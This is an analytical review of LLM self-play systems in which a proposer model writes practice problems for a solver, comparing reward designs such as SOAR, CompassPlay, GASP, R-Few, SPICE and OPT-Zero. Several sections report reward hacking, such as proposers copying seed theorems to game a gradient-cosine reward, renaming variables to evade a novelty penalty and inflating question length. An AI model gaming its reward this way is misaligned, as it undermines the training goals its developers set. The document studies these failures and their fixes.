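On MATH, 128 human-written problems chosen at random from its training set did slightly better than 128 from the progress proposers, and on HARP the two were about equal. The progress reward therefore produced practice material roughly as useful as ordinary human exercises. This is valuable only when no such exercises are available, which is the situation Sundaram's group deliberately studied.

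Solvers trained on the targets plus the problems SOAR saved at promotions scored 18.9 ± 5.3 on MATH and 12.3 ± 2.0 on HARP. The promoted solvers scored 18.1 ± 2.4 and 11.8 ± 1.2. The saved collections contain 128 to 256 problems, or two to four promoted sets, so these averages don't represent any runs that earned fewer promotions.

A MATH proposer trained to write useful problems did no better than the starting model when it attempted the target problems itself.

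### Three learnability proposers

The progress proposers clearly helped on MATH, where they doubled the score achieved by training on the targets alone. Their advantage over the learnability proposers is less certain. On MATH it is 5.0 points, or about 18 of the roughly 360 held-out problems. If each proposer counts as one observation, the published spreads imply a standard error of about 4.7 points for this difference. On HARP, the difference is 1.6 points with a standard error of about 1.5. These standard errors are rough because the spreads mix variation between proposers with variation between solvers, but chance could plausibly explain either difference. The HARP result also doesn't independently confirm the MATH result, because both involve the same three learnability proposers.

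Much of the difference may come from one of the three learnability proposers. Its problems led to little or no progress on any of the three datasets, while at least some of the others wrote what Sundaram and colleagues call highly effective curricula. If solvers trained on the failed proposer's MATH problems scored 9.6, the same as with the targets alone, the other two proposers would have averaged about 16.4. The progress reward's advantage over those two would then be 2.7 points instead of 5.0.

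The failures on every dataset come from one training run tested three times, so they count as a single piece of evidence against the learnability reward. None of the eight progress proposers failed this way. But if failure had nothing to do with the reward, the one bad proposer among the eleven would still be a learnability proposer 27% of the time. The result is a reason to suspect that the learnability reward is less reliable, but it can't show how often such failures occur.

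The progress reward isn't always reliable either. In one variation, the proposer wrote each question and its answer in response to separate prompts, which made the format filter unnecessary. The reward soon levelled off, and no run earned more than one promotion. Solvers that practised on 128 problems from these proposers scored 8.0 ± 1.3 on MATH, slightly below the score for the targets alone. With sets of 32 problems instead of 64 during the proposer's training, the score was 11.1 ± 7.1, a spread nearly as wide as that of the learnability proposers.

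A seemingly minor change to the prompting therefore removed most of the benefit. Sundaram and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that progress rewards reliably avoid the typical instability of learnability rewards, but these runs don't support so strong a conclusion. The abstract is sensibly more specific than the earlier version, which compared progress rewards with the "intrinsic" rewards of previous self-play systems in general. It now specifies learnability rewards, the only intrinsic kind that the experiment tested.

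All these results come from one 3-billion-parameter model. Sundaram's slides report the same trends in newer experiments with 8 billion parameters but give no numbers.

### What else differed between the rewards?

The largest confound is access to target data. Every progress reward came from testing solvers on real competition problems with known answers. The learnability proposers received no information about those problems except the list of subjects in the prompt both groups shared. The progress proposers might have done better because measured improvement is a good reward, or because any information about the targets helps.

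In Self-Guided Self-Play, the proposer without the Guide beat ordinary reinforcement learning only when it could see the unsolved theorems, which suggests that this information matters a lot. A fairer baseline for SOAR would give the learnability proposers some of the training targets as well, or multiply their reward by a score for relevance to those targets. But the proposers might copy any targets they saw.

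OlympiadBench offers a partial check on whether the progress reward's benefit extends beyond its targets, because none of the proposers had received rewards based on it. There, the progress proposers trained for MATH scored 9.0 and the learnability proposers 9.1. The progress proposers trained for HARP scored 11.1, but the spreads overlap heavily. Much of the benefit therefore seems specific to the targets. That is fine if the developer cares about those targets, but the results only weakly support the idea that progress rewards produce better teachers in general.

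The form of the learnability reward could matter too. The baseline used Absolute Zero's 1 − s, but Sundaram and colleagues describe a target solve rate of about 50% on the project page and in the slides. If the system measured s with the solver's usual 32 attempts, a solve rate of about 11% would earn the most reward, by the earlier calculation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a reward that peaks at 50% would have performed.

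In Chae and colleagues' test with Absolute Zero, swapping one formula for the other made little difference, but Python computed the answers in that test. In SOAR, the proposer writes its own answer keys. When a key is wrong and the solver occasionally matches it, 1 − s gives a much higher reward than R-Zero's formula does, so a formula designed for verified answers might work badly without them.

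This also makes it hard to apply the comparison to coding or formal proofs. A verifier would remove the ambiguous problems and wrong answers that both the learnability and the progress proposers wrote, and either reward might gain more from this.

*CompassPlay* tests SOAR on coding problems that Python verifies. No public code was available, so the researchers built their own version, which finished with lower accuracy than their gradient-based method. But they ran it only once and for only 20 rounds, whereas Sundaram's group evaluated proposers after 170 or 200. A run that short can't show whether progress rewards beat learnability rewards on verified tasks.

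### More correct answers, less learning

Sundaram's group also examined the problems themselves. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different problems, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each problem was well posed and whether its stated answer was right:

| | Untrained proposer | Learnability proposers | Progress proposers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
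| Vendi score for 128 problems | 34.9 | 10.8 | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |
| Well posed | 53.6% | 63.5% | 70.0% |
| Correct answer | 23.2% | 55.5% | 36.5% |
| Arithmetic error in the answer | 23.7% | 5.7% | 29.0% |
| Ambiguous or missing information | 42.4% | 33.6% | 21.3% |

The learnability proposers lost 69% of the untrained proposer's variety, while the progress proposers lost between 1% and 8%. Unlike the difference in accuracy, this difference is much too large to come from the choice of sample, because repeatedly drawing 128 problems gave standard deviations of only 1 to 2 points. These standard deviations don't measure variation between proposers, but a second measure of variety, based on the average distance between embeddings, also fell during the learnability runs and stayed level in the progress runs.

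The learnability proposers' problems had correct answers more often, but solvers learned less from them. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a solver is stuck, the coherence and variety of the problems matter more than whether their answers are correct.

Among the well-posed problems, 87% of the learnability proposers' answers were correct, compared with 52% for the progress proposers. The learnability reward probably explains the difference. If the answer key contains an arithmetic slip, the solver's attempts will usually all fail to match it, and the proposer earns nothing. The proposer can avoid this by writing problems it can solve reliably. Ambiguous problems are less risky for the proposer because the solver may sometimes guess the intended meaning, and the learnability proposers still wrote many of them.

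Under the progress reward, a wrong answer key may do little harm. If none of the solver's attempts match the key, none earns points for correctness, so the problem hardly changes the solver, apart from the effect of small formatting rewards. A set of 64 problems can therefore be useful because of the 23 or so with correct answers, while most of the others have little effect. A wrong key does damage when some attempts match it, but Wilson and colleagues' work suggests that unrelated errors largely cancel out. Errors in a varied set are probably less alike than errors in a narrow one.

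If this explanation is right, the solvers learned despite the wrong answers, and correct ones would have helped. The comparison can't rule this out because the two groups of problems also differed in variety and probably in difficulty and subject. A cleaner test would be to correct the answers to the progress proposers' well-posed problems and train new solvers on both versions. Solvers trained on the human-written MATH problems, which are varied and should nearly all have correct answers, did slightly better on all three datasets than those trained on the progress proposers' problems.

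It is also unclear how much the lack of variety hurt. The paper gives one Vendi score for the learnability reward, not one for each proposer, so it doesn't show whether the proposer that failed was narrower than the others. If all three were equally narrow, something else must explain why one failed, since at least one taught its solvers well.

Sundaram and colleagues describe the loss of variety as evidence of reward hacking. The learnability reward did rise smoothly while variety fell, but narrowing alone doesn't prove gaming. The direct test is whether problems from the learnability-trained proposers are worse for teaching than problems from the untrained proposer. The paper plots results for the untrained proposer but omits them from its tables. In the MATH plots, training on problems from every kind of proposer, including the untrained one, beats training on the targets alone.

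### Was variety rewarded or just left alone?

The problems may have stayed varied because a progress reward favours a mixture, as argued earlier. Alternatively, the reward may have been too noisy to have much effect on a proposer whose problems were already varied.

A progress reward may give a weak signal because it depends on a few extra correct answers after a short training run, whereas a learnability reward averages 64 scores that depend directly on the problems in the set. In the *CompassPlay* version of SOAR, the four sets in each round (256 problems in total) received between two and four different reward values, so in some rounds several sets tied and the reward couldn't distinguish them.

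The progress proposers did change, however. The share of ambiguous problems fell from 42.4% to 21.3%, and the share of well-posed ones rose by 16 points, more than under the learnability reward. In one HARP run, the problems shifted from word problems and basic formulas towards short questions full of equations. Such large changes would be unexpected if the reward had no effect.

The gain in the problems' usefulness is harder to judge. On MATH and HARP, solvers that practised on the progress proposers' problems did about as well as the best runs with the untrained proposer's problems, and on MATH they did so more consistently. On OlympiadBench, the two groups overlapped more. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the untrained model can already write useful problems and that training makes it do so more reliably. This is a fairly small change in the proposer, so training could leave the variety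 of its problems intact without encouraging variety.

An experiment could separate these explanations by starting with a proposer that has already lost some variety, such as one from partway through a learnability run, when its Vendi score is around 20. The researchers would then continue training two copies of it. One copy would receive real progress rewards. The other would receive the same rewards shuffled at random among the four sets in each round, so that they had the same size but carried no information about how useful each set was.

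If progress rewards favour variety, the Vendi score should rise in the copy with real rewards but not in the one with shuffled rewards. If it stays near 20 in both, the signal is probably too weak to matter. A rise in both would suggest another cause, such as a penalty that pulls the proposer back towards its original behaviour. Starting from a fully collapsed proposer would be less informative, because it might never write the other kinds of problem and so never earn a reward for them.

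Another experiment could reduce the noise in the signal by testing each trained solver on all 359 MATH targets instead of 64 and by training more copies on each set. If variety persists only because of noise, it should shrink as the noise falls. If variety persists while the problems become more useful, that would be good evidence that progress rewards favour a mixture.

### Why didn't SOAR need a validity gate?

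Pu and colleagues found that no reward they tried could keep self-play on Python problems stable without a strict validity gate. SOAR had only its format filter. Claude judged that 30% of the progress proposers' problems were not well posed and that almost two thirds lacked a correct answer.

The two results don't strictly conflict, because Pu's group never tested a progress reward. But they don't show that a progress reward can replace the gate, because two of SOAR's three learnability proposers also worked without the gate, using the same format filter. Other features of SOAR must therefore have made invalid problems less dangerous.

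One difference is the length of training. Without a gate, Pu's self-agreement solvers collapsed after about 200 steps, whereas SOAR resets its solver to its previous state after 10. A bad set of problems can waste a round, but it can damage the next round's starting solver only if SOAR promotes a solver trained on it.

Promotion is also a kind of gate, because sets are promoted only after tests on real problems. The runs behind the saved collections promoted only two to four of about 800 sets. The tests can't identify an invalid problem within a good set, and some of the saved problems do have wrong answers, but they keep out most sets that are harmful overall.

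The source of the answer key also matters. SOAR's solver has to match a key written by a separate network, so it earns nothing extra for agreeing with itself on some other answer, as Pu's self-agreement solvers do. If the key is wrong or arbitrary, usually no attempt matches it and the problem has little effect.

Finally, the solvers in the main comparison also trained on real targets with correct answers. For MATH, they trained on the proposed problems for 64 steps and then only on the targets. For HARP, they trained on a mix of both throughout, but there were 714 targets and only 128 proposed problems. If the solver drew each problem equally often, problems that weren't well posed made up about 5% of its training.

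On HARP, though, solvers that practised on problems from the untrained or learnability proposers tended to get worse late in training when measured with many attempts per problem. Solvers that practised on the progress proposers' problems were more stable. The reported MATH and HARP scores come from around the point where each solver's training reward levelled off, so they don't fully reflect any later decline.

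Testing whether a progress reward can work without a gate would require removing SOAR's other protections. Researchers could train one solver continuously on each proposer's problems for several hundred steps, with no resets and no real target problems in the mixture, then repeat the runs with a gate that admits only problems with verified answers. If the progress proposers' solvers stayed stable without the gate while the learnability proposers' solvers collapsed, the progress reward would be providing some of the gate's protection. If both collapsed, SOAR's stability would have come from its short runs, resets and real problems.

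## Cheaper ways to tie the reward to outside tasks

SOAR spends most of its computation on training copies of the solver just to find out what a set of problems is worth. Other systems use outside material without these trial runs. How much the material helps depends on where it enters the loop:

- **The reward.** Outside problems affect the proposer's score, so training pushes the proposer towards problems that seem to help with them.
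- **The prompt.** The proposer sees real problems or documents before it writes. This influences what its problems are about, but the reward may still favour useless problems on those subjects.
- **The answer key.** A document or a program supplies the answer. This protects the solver from learning the proposer's mistakes but doesn't make a problem worth solving.

### A gradient instead of a training run

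*CompassPlay* (September 2026) keeps outside problems in the reward but replaces SOAR's trial runs with a calculation. It needs some reference problems with known solutions. Let L(θ) be the solver's average loss on them, which is high when the solver finds the correct solutions improbable. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed problem, paired with a verified solution. A small training step on that problem changes the solver's parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The loss on the reference problems then falls by

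L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩,

where g_ref is the gradient of L. The inner product ⟨g, g_ref⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, practising the proposed problem should help with the reference problems. If it is negative, practice should hurt.

The inner product also grows with the length of g, so a proposer could raise it by writing problems with large gradients that point only roughly in the right direction. The reward is therefore the cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both gradients and ranges from −1 to 1.

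Suppose a model had only two parameters and the reference gradient were (1, 1). A problem with the gradient (0.5, 0.5) has an inner product of 1 and a cosine of 1. A problem with the gradient (4, −1) has an inner product of 3 but a cosine of only 0.51, because much of its effect on the model is unrelated to the reference problems.

The cosine also has a drawback. It doesn't depend on how much the solver would learn, so a problem that barely changes the solver can get the maximum reward if the change is in the right direction. To limit this, only problems that the solver gets right in some but not all of its eight attempts are eligible for the reward. In a test with one run of each version, the cosine finished ahead of the inner product by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics, although the inner product had led in mathematics for much of the run.

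The calculation also assumes that the solver learns by imitating a correct solution, but the solver learns by reinforcement from its own attempts. Using estimates of the reinforcement learning gradient for both the proposed and the reference problems should match the solver's training more closely. However, this increased a 200-step run from 93 to 161 GPU-hours, and accuracy was lower for the same amount of computation.

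Scoring each problem separately avoids SOAR's difficulty with sharing one reward among 64 problems, but it also removes SOAR's incentive for variety within a batch. The best kind of problem may still change during training, because the reference gradient changes as the solver learns.

### Gains over a difficulty reward

The coding experiment used Absolute Zero's setup with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 problems from the MATH training set, which the proposer never saw. The solver still practised only coding problems. These are the average accuracies over the last quarter of training, with the standard deviation across three runs where available:

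| | Coding | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the solver trained (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Proposer trained with 1 − s | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Proposer trained with the cosine | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The cosine reward gained 1.5 points over 1 − s in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The coding gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The mathematics gain is only 1.5 times its standard error, even though the reference problems were mathematical. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the reference set, the run that trained only the solver scored highest, at 66.1, compared with 63.3 for the cosine reward and 60.7 for 1 − s.

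As with SOAR, access to target data confounds this comparison. The cosine reward used information about mathematics problems and 1 − s did not, so the result doesn't show that a gradient is the best way to use that information.

The gradients also take time to compute. A 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours with the cosine and 71 with 1 − s. After 60 GPU-hours, the two rewards scored about the same in coding (57.2 and 57.4) and in mathematics (47.1 and 46.9). After 69 GPU-hours, the cosine led by 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. So if computation is the main constraint, the cosine's advantage is much smaller than in the main table.

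The cosine reward saves even more compute when compared with SOAR. The researchers' own version of SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for a single run of 20 rounds, or about 5.5 per round, while a step with the cosine reward took about 0.5. The accuracy comparison is less informative because that SOAR run finished at 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in mathematics, below the starting model in both, whereas Sundaram and colleagues' solvers improved.

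The reimplementation differed from the original recipe in five ways, including a different algorithm for training the solver copies. It also relied on ten steps of coding practice to enable the model to solve mathematics problems it had failed 32 times, which may be too much to expect from such short training.

### When the proposer can see the reference

A second experiment, in Lean, shows how a proposer can game the cosine. It adapted Self-Guided Self-Play and used the same 3,323 target theorems, but no outside collection of proofs. The proposer received a seed, which was a target theorem the solver had already proved, and wrote a new theorem. Its reward was the cosine between the gradient for the new theorem's proofs and the gradient for the seed's proof.

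The easiest way to match the seed's gradient is to copy the seed. A copy has the same proofs, so the cosine between its gradient and the seed's is close to 1, and a new theorem is unlikely to score higher. Copies could also pass the difficulty filter, because the solver still failed some of its attempts at theorems it had proved before.

By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were near-copies, meaning their token overlap with their seeds was above 0.8. (The overlap is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both statements, divided by the number that appear in either.) With 1 − s as the reward, near-copies made up less than 1% of eligible theorems by round 40. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% of the theorems rewarded under the cosine were identical to their seeds except for theorem and variable names.

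The fix was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor of 1 minus the overlap. A copy with a cosine of 0.98 and an overlap of 0.95 then gets a reward of 0.05, while a related theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 gets 0.30. Near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on.

A model can get around the factor by renaming variables, which lowers the overlap without changing the mathematics. At round 40, 1.5% of the theorems counted as near-copies by their raw text. After the researchers standardised the names, 4.5% did, even under a stricter threshold. Both figures are small, but the model might learn to exploit this loophole in a longer run.

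Removing each factor in turn shows that both were useful:

| Proposer's reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Average lead over 1 − s, in theorems proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

The result for novelty alone supports the earlier objection that a problem can be new but useless. The cosine alone did slightly better than 1 − s despite the copying, perhaps because practising theorems that the solver proves only sometimes is still useful.

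With both factors, the solver proved as many targets in 93 rounds as it did in 150 with 1 − s. This took 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652, or 40% fewer. But progress was slow by then, so proving slightly more theorems meant reaching the same total much sooner. At round 150, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with both factors and 2,010 with 1 − s, a difference of 21, and each reward was run once.

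### Hard problems in the prompt

Another method puts outside problems in the prompt and leaves the reward unchanged. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) does this with programming problems that the solver can't yet solve, called goalposts. The goalposts are 146 of 601 problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed each of them in 100 attempts at every stage of several reinforcement learning runs, and Absolute Zero's published model had also failed them all.

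Each round of GASP has three steps:

1. The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier variant, called a lemma. GASP accepts it if the solver succeeds in 30% to 70% of ten attempts.
2. The proposer sees only the lemma and writes a harder variant, called a lift, which needs a solve rate between 10% and 50%.
3. The solver trains on both, and Python checks its answers.

The proposer's rewards depend only on the solve rate, and peak at 50% for lemmas and 10% for lifts. Copying a goalpost gets no reward, because the solver would fail the copy too. This is an advantage over the Lean experiment in *CompassPlay*, where the seeds were theorems the solver could already prove.

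In one example, the goalpost problem is to find the largest number of cells that a man in iron armour can reach from any starting cell in a grid with magnets that stop him from moving. The lemma is to find the largest connected region of open cells in a maze, which is a sensible first step. The lift then allows diagonal connections, which makes the problem harder but no closer to one that involves magnets.

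Another lemma shows that a good goalpost doesn't guarantee a sensible problem. The goalpost is to count the ways to reach a certain stair under rules that limit steps down. The lemma drops those limits, so a person could go up and down forever and the number of ways is infinite. The proposer's Python program for the lemma still runs, so the answer key matches the program but not the problem as written. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether lemmas and lifts lead towards the goalpost, and that models often borrow a problem's surface details or just add constraints.

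On 216 newer LiveCodeBench problems, GASP's pass@20 averaged 33.7% over three runs, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero's published model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 601 real problems reached 33.1%, and combining it with GASP gave 34.5%.

The gain of 2.5 points over Absolute Zero is hard to attribute to the goalposts. It amounts to five or six of the 216 problems, and the researchers used the same problems to pick each GASP run's best checkpoint. GASP also differs from Absolute Zero in its reward formulas, the types of problem proposed and its filters. A version with these changes but no goalposts would be a better comparison.

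GASP also solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once, counting all three runs. It often solved a goalpost at one checkpoint and failed it at the next, so these problems were still at the edge of its ability. Some successes may be luck, since testing many checkpoints gives a model thousands of attempts at each problem. But luck probably doesn't explain all of them, because a version that wrote only hard variants solved just 2. A version that wrote only medium variants solved 11, so the easier practice problems seem to matter most for the goalposts.

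Including real problems in the prompt did not alone prevent the proposed problems from becoming narrow. GASP also rejects any proposal that is too similar to an earlier one. Without this filter, new problems became increasingly similar to old ones, and the spread in pass@20 between runs rose from 0.3 to 1.5 points. These runs solved only 3 goalposts in the same number of steps as the full system, and 14 after running almost four times as long.

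### A small set of human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, by Yu and colleagues, describes R-Few, which adds human-labelled questions to R-Zero. These are a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of the 232,000 questions in WebInstruct, a collection from the web. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of these examples. The solver also trains on the human questions, which carry extra weight in its reward.

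The proposer's reward is still R-Zero's difficulty score minus a repetition penalty. The paper describes an additional term for similarity to the human examples, but neither the reward formula nor the published algorithm includes it. The outside material therefore enters the prompt and the solver's training data, not the proposer's reward. These are the averages over nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks:

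| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few did slightly better than a system that used 20 times as many human questions. But the experiments don't separate the effect of showing examples to the proposer from the effect of training the solver on them. An R-Zero solver that also practised on 11,600 real questions might achieve much of the same gain. Training the proposer does seem to help, since the larger model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 without it.

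The examples had a clearer effect on the form of the questions. In R-Zero, the variety of two-word sequences fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer questions contain more different word pairs. Yu and colleagues interpret the added length as reward hacking. R-Few's questions stayed stable in length and variety while becoming harder. The variety measure only counts word pairs, so it can't show whether the questions required varied skills.

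When the human questions came from a single subject, the model tended to improve most in that subject. But R-Few still uses majority votes as the answer keys for its synthetic questions, so the solver can learn from mistakes that its answers have in common. The human questions may make those mistakes a smaller part of the training, but they can't correct them.

### Questions from documents

Documents can provide both the subject of a question and its answer. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the proposer passages from 20,000 web documents and had it write questions with answers based on them. The solver had to answer without seeing the passage, so the proposer had information that the solver lacked, even though both roles used the same model.

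One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. At step 50, the proposer used it to ask for the Moon's diameter. At step 480, the proposer described an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asked how far away the star is. The later question gives the moon's diameter and distance but gives the star's diameter only as equal to the Sun's, so the solver has to recall the Sun's diameter before it can work out the answer by comparing ratios.

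SPICE improved all four base models tested. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average over 11 benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero and 40.7 for Absolute Zero. With a much larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, as a fixed proposer, the average was 43.0.

In a separate comparison, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Removing the documents takes away both the proposer's source of subjects and its source of answers, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. The subjects have some influence, since using only mathematical documents gave the best mathematics results and using only general ones gave the best general reasoning results.

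The proposer's reward is still a learnability reward, the bell curve mentioned earlier that peaks at a 50% solve rate. Liu and colleagues also tried other rewards while keeping the documents:

| Proposer's reward | Mathematics | General reasoning | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero's 1 − s | 48.2 | 30.8 | 40.7 |
| 1 for any mixture of right and wrong answers | 48.6 | 31.6 | 41.4 |
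| R-Zero's formula | 50.0 | 33.9 | 43.6 |
| SPICE's bell curve | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Changing the reward from 1 − s to the bell curve therefore made a 4.2-point difference, more than the documents did. This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' finding that moving Absolute Zero's target to 50% didn't help.

The answer keys may explain the conflict. In Absolute Zero, Python computes them, but in SPICE the proposer extracts them from the passage and nothing checks them. If the solver matches a wrong key once in eight attempts, the 1 − s reward gives the proposer 0.875, while the bell-curve reward gives it 0.37.

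A question can be useless even if its answer key is correct. Suppose a passage mentions how many people attended a village fair, and the proposer writes a four-option multiple-choice question about it. A solver that has never seen the passage can only guess, so it succeeds about a quarter of the time. As with the hidden four-sided die, the question earns almost the maximum reward under 1 − s.

The question would earn an average of 0.68 under the bell-curve reward with eight attempts, compared with 0.91 for a question the solver gets right half the time. SPICE prompts the model to write questions that can be solved without the passage, but its reward doesn't enforce this. Documents can therefore make questions more varied and their answers more reliable without ensuring that the solver learns anything beyond isolated facts.

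*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later system with the same first author, also changes the reward. The proposer uses documents to write whole interactive tasks as Python programs, each with a hint. The proposer's reward is the difference between the solver's results with and without the hint, so tasks that are impossible even with the hint earn nothing. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best method that trained on a fixed set of tasks.

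This reward still compares the model only with itself. In principle, a hint that revealed the result of a hidden coin flip would raise the solver's success rate from 50% to 100% and earn the proposer a reward, even though the task teaches nothing.

### Answers from an optimisation program

In some subjects, existing software can compute the answer to almost any well-formed problem. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such software for planning problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The "solver" in the title is Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, rather than the model being trained.

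In OPT-Zero, the proposer writes a story, a mathematical model of it, and code that solves the model. Gurobi solves the mathematical model independently, and the best value it finds becomes the answer key. The learning model receives only the story and must write its own mathematical model and code.

The proposer's reward is the product of three scores. Validity is 1 if Gurobi finds an optimal solution and 0 otherwise. Correctness is 1 if the proposer's code gives the same value and 0.3 if it doesn't. The structure score ranges from 0.2 to 1 and depends on features such as the number of variables and constraints and how closely they are connected.

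The solve rate affects this reward only indirectly, through the target size for new problems, which is based on recent problems that the learning model solved 25% to 75% of the time. The solve rate also determines which problems the model practises. The structure score falls if a problem splits into parts that share no variables, so it also discourages the proposer from joining unrelated questions to make a harder one, a trick described earlier.

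OPT-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on 1,492 test problems from 68.4% to 90.3% without any human-written training problems. StepORLM, which used about 50,000 annotated examples, scored 90.4%. OPT-Zero's accuracy was 84.3% when the proposer was not trained and 86.9% when the proposer's reward was 1 for a correct proposal and 0 otherwise.

Training the proposer may have helped by giving the model direct practice in the skills that the tests measure, as well as by producing better problems. The two roles share their weights, and the proposer has to write mathematical models and code to be rewarded for a correct proposal.

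Jiang and colleagues also tested a proposer trained on solve rates. Accuracy was about 81%, lower than without proposer training. But they trained this proposer with DPO, on pairs of better and worse problems, instead of with GRPO, so the result may reflect the training method as much as the reward.

Gurobi prevents the proposer from earning reward with impossible problems, and it computes the right answer to the mathematical model. But it can't check that the story describes the same mathematical model. If the story leaves out a cost, the learning model can reason correctly from the story and still get an answer that doesn't match Gurobi's. Discarding problems that the learning model never solves removes some of these mismatches.

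A problem can also get a high structure score when some of its parts don't matter. In one problem from the fifth round, a delivery company has 100 units of a resource and can run at most 20 routes. No route needs more than 4 units, so the company can never use more than 80 and the limit of 100 makes no difference. The structure score can't detect this, so the proposer can earn credit for a constraint that the learning model can safely ignore.
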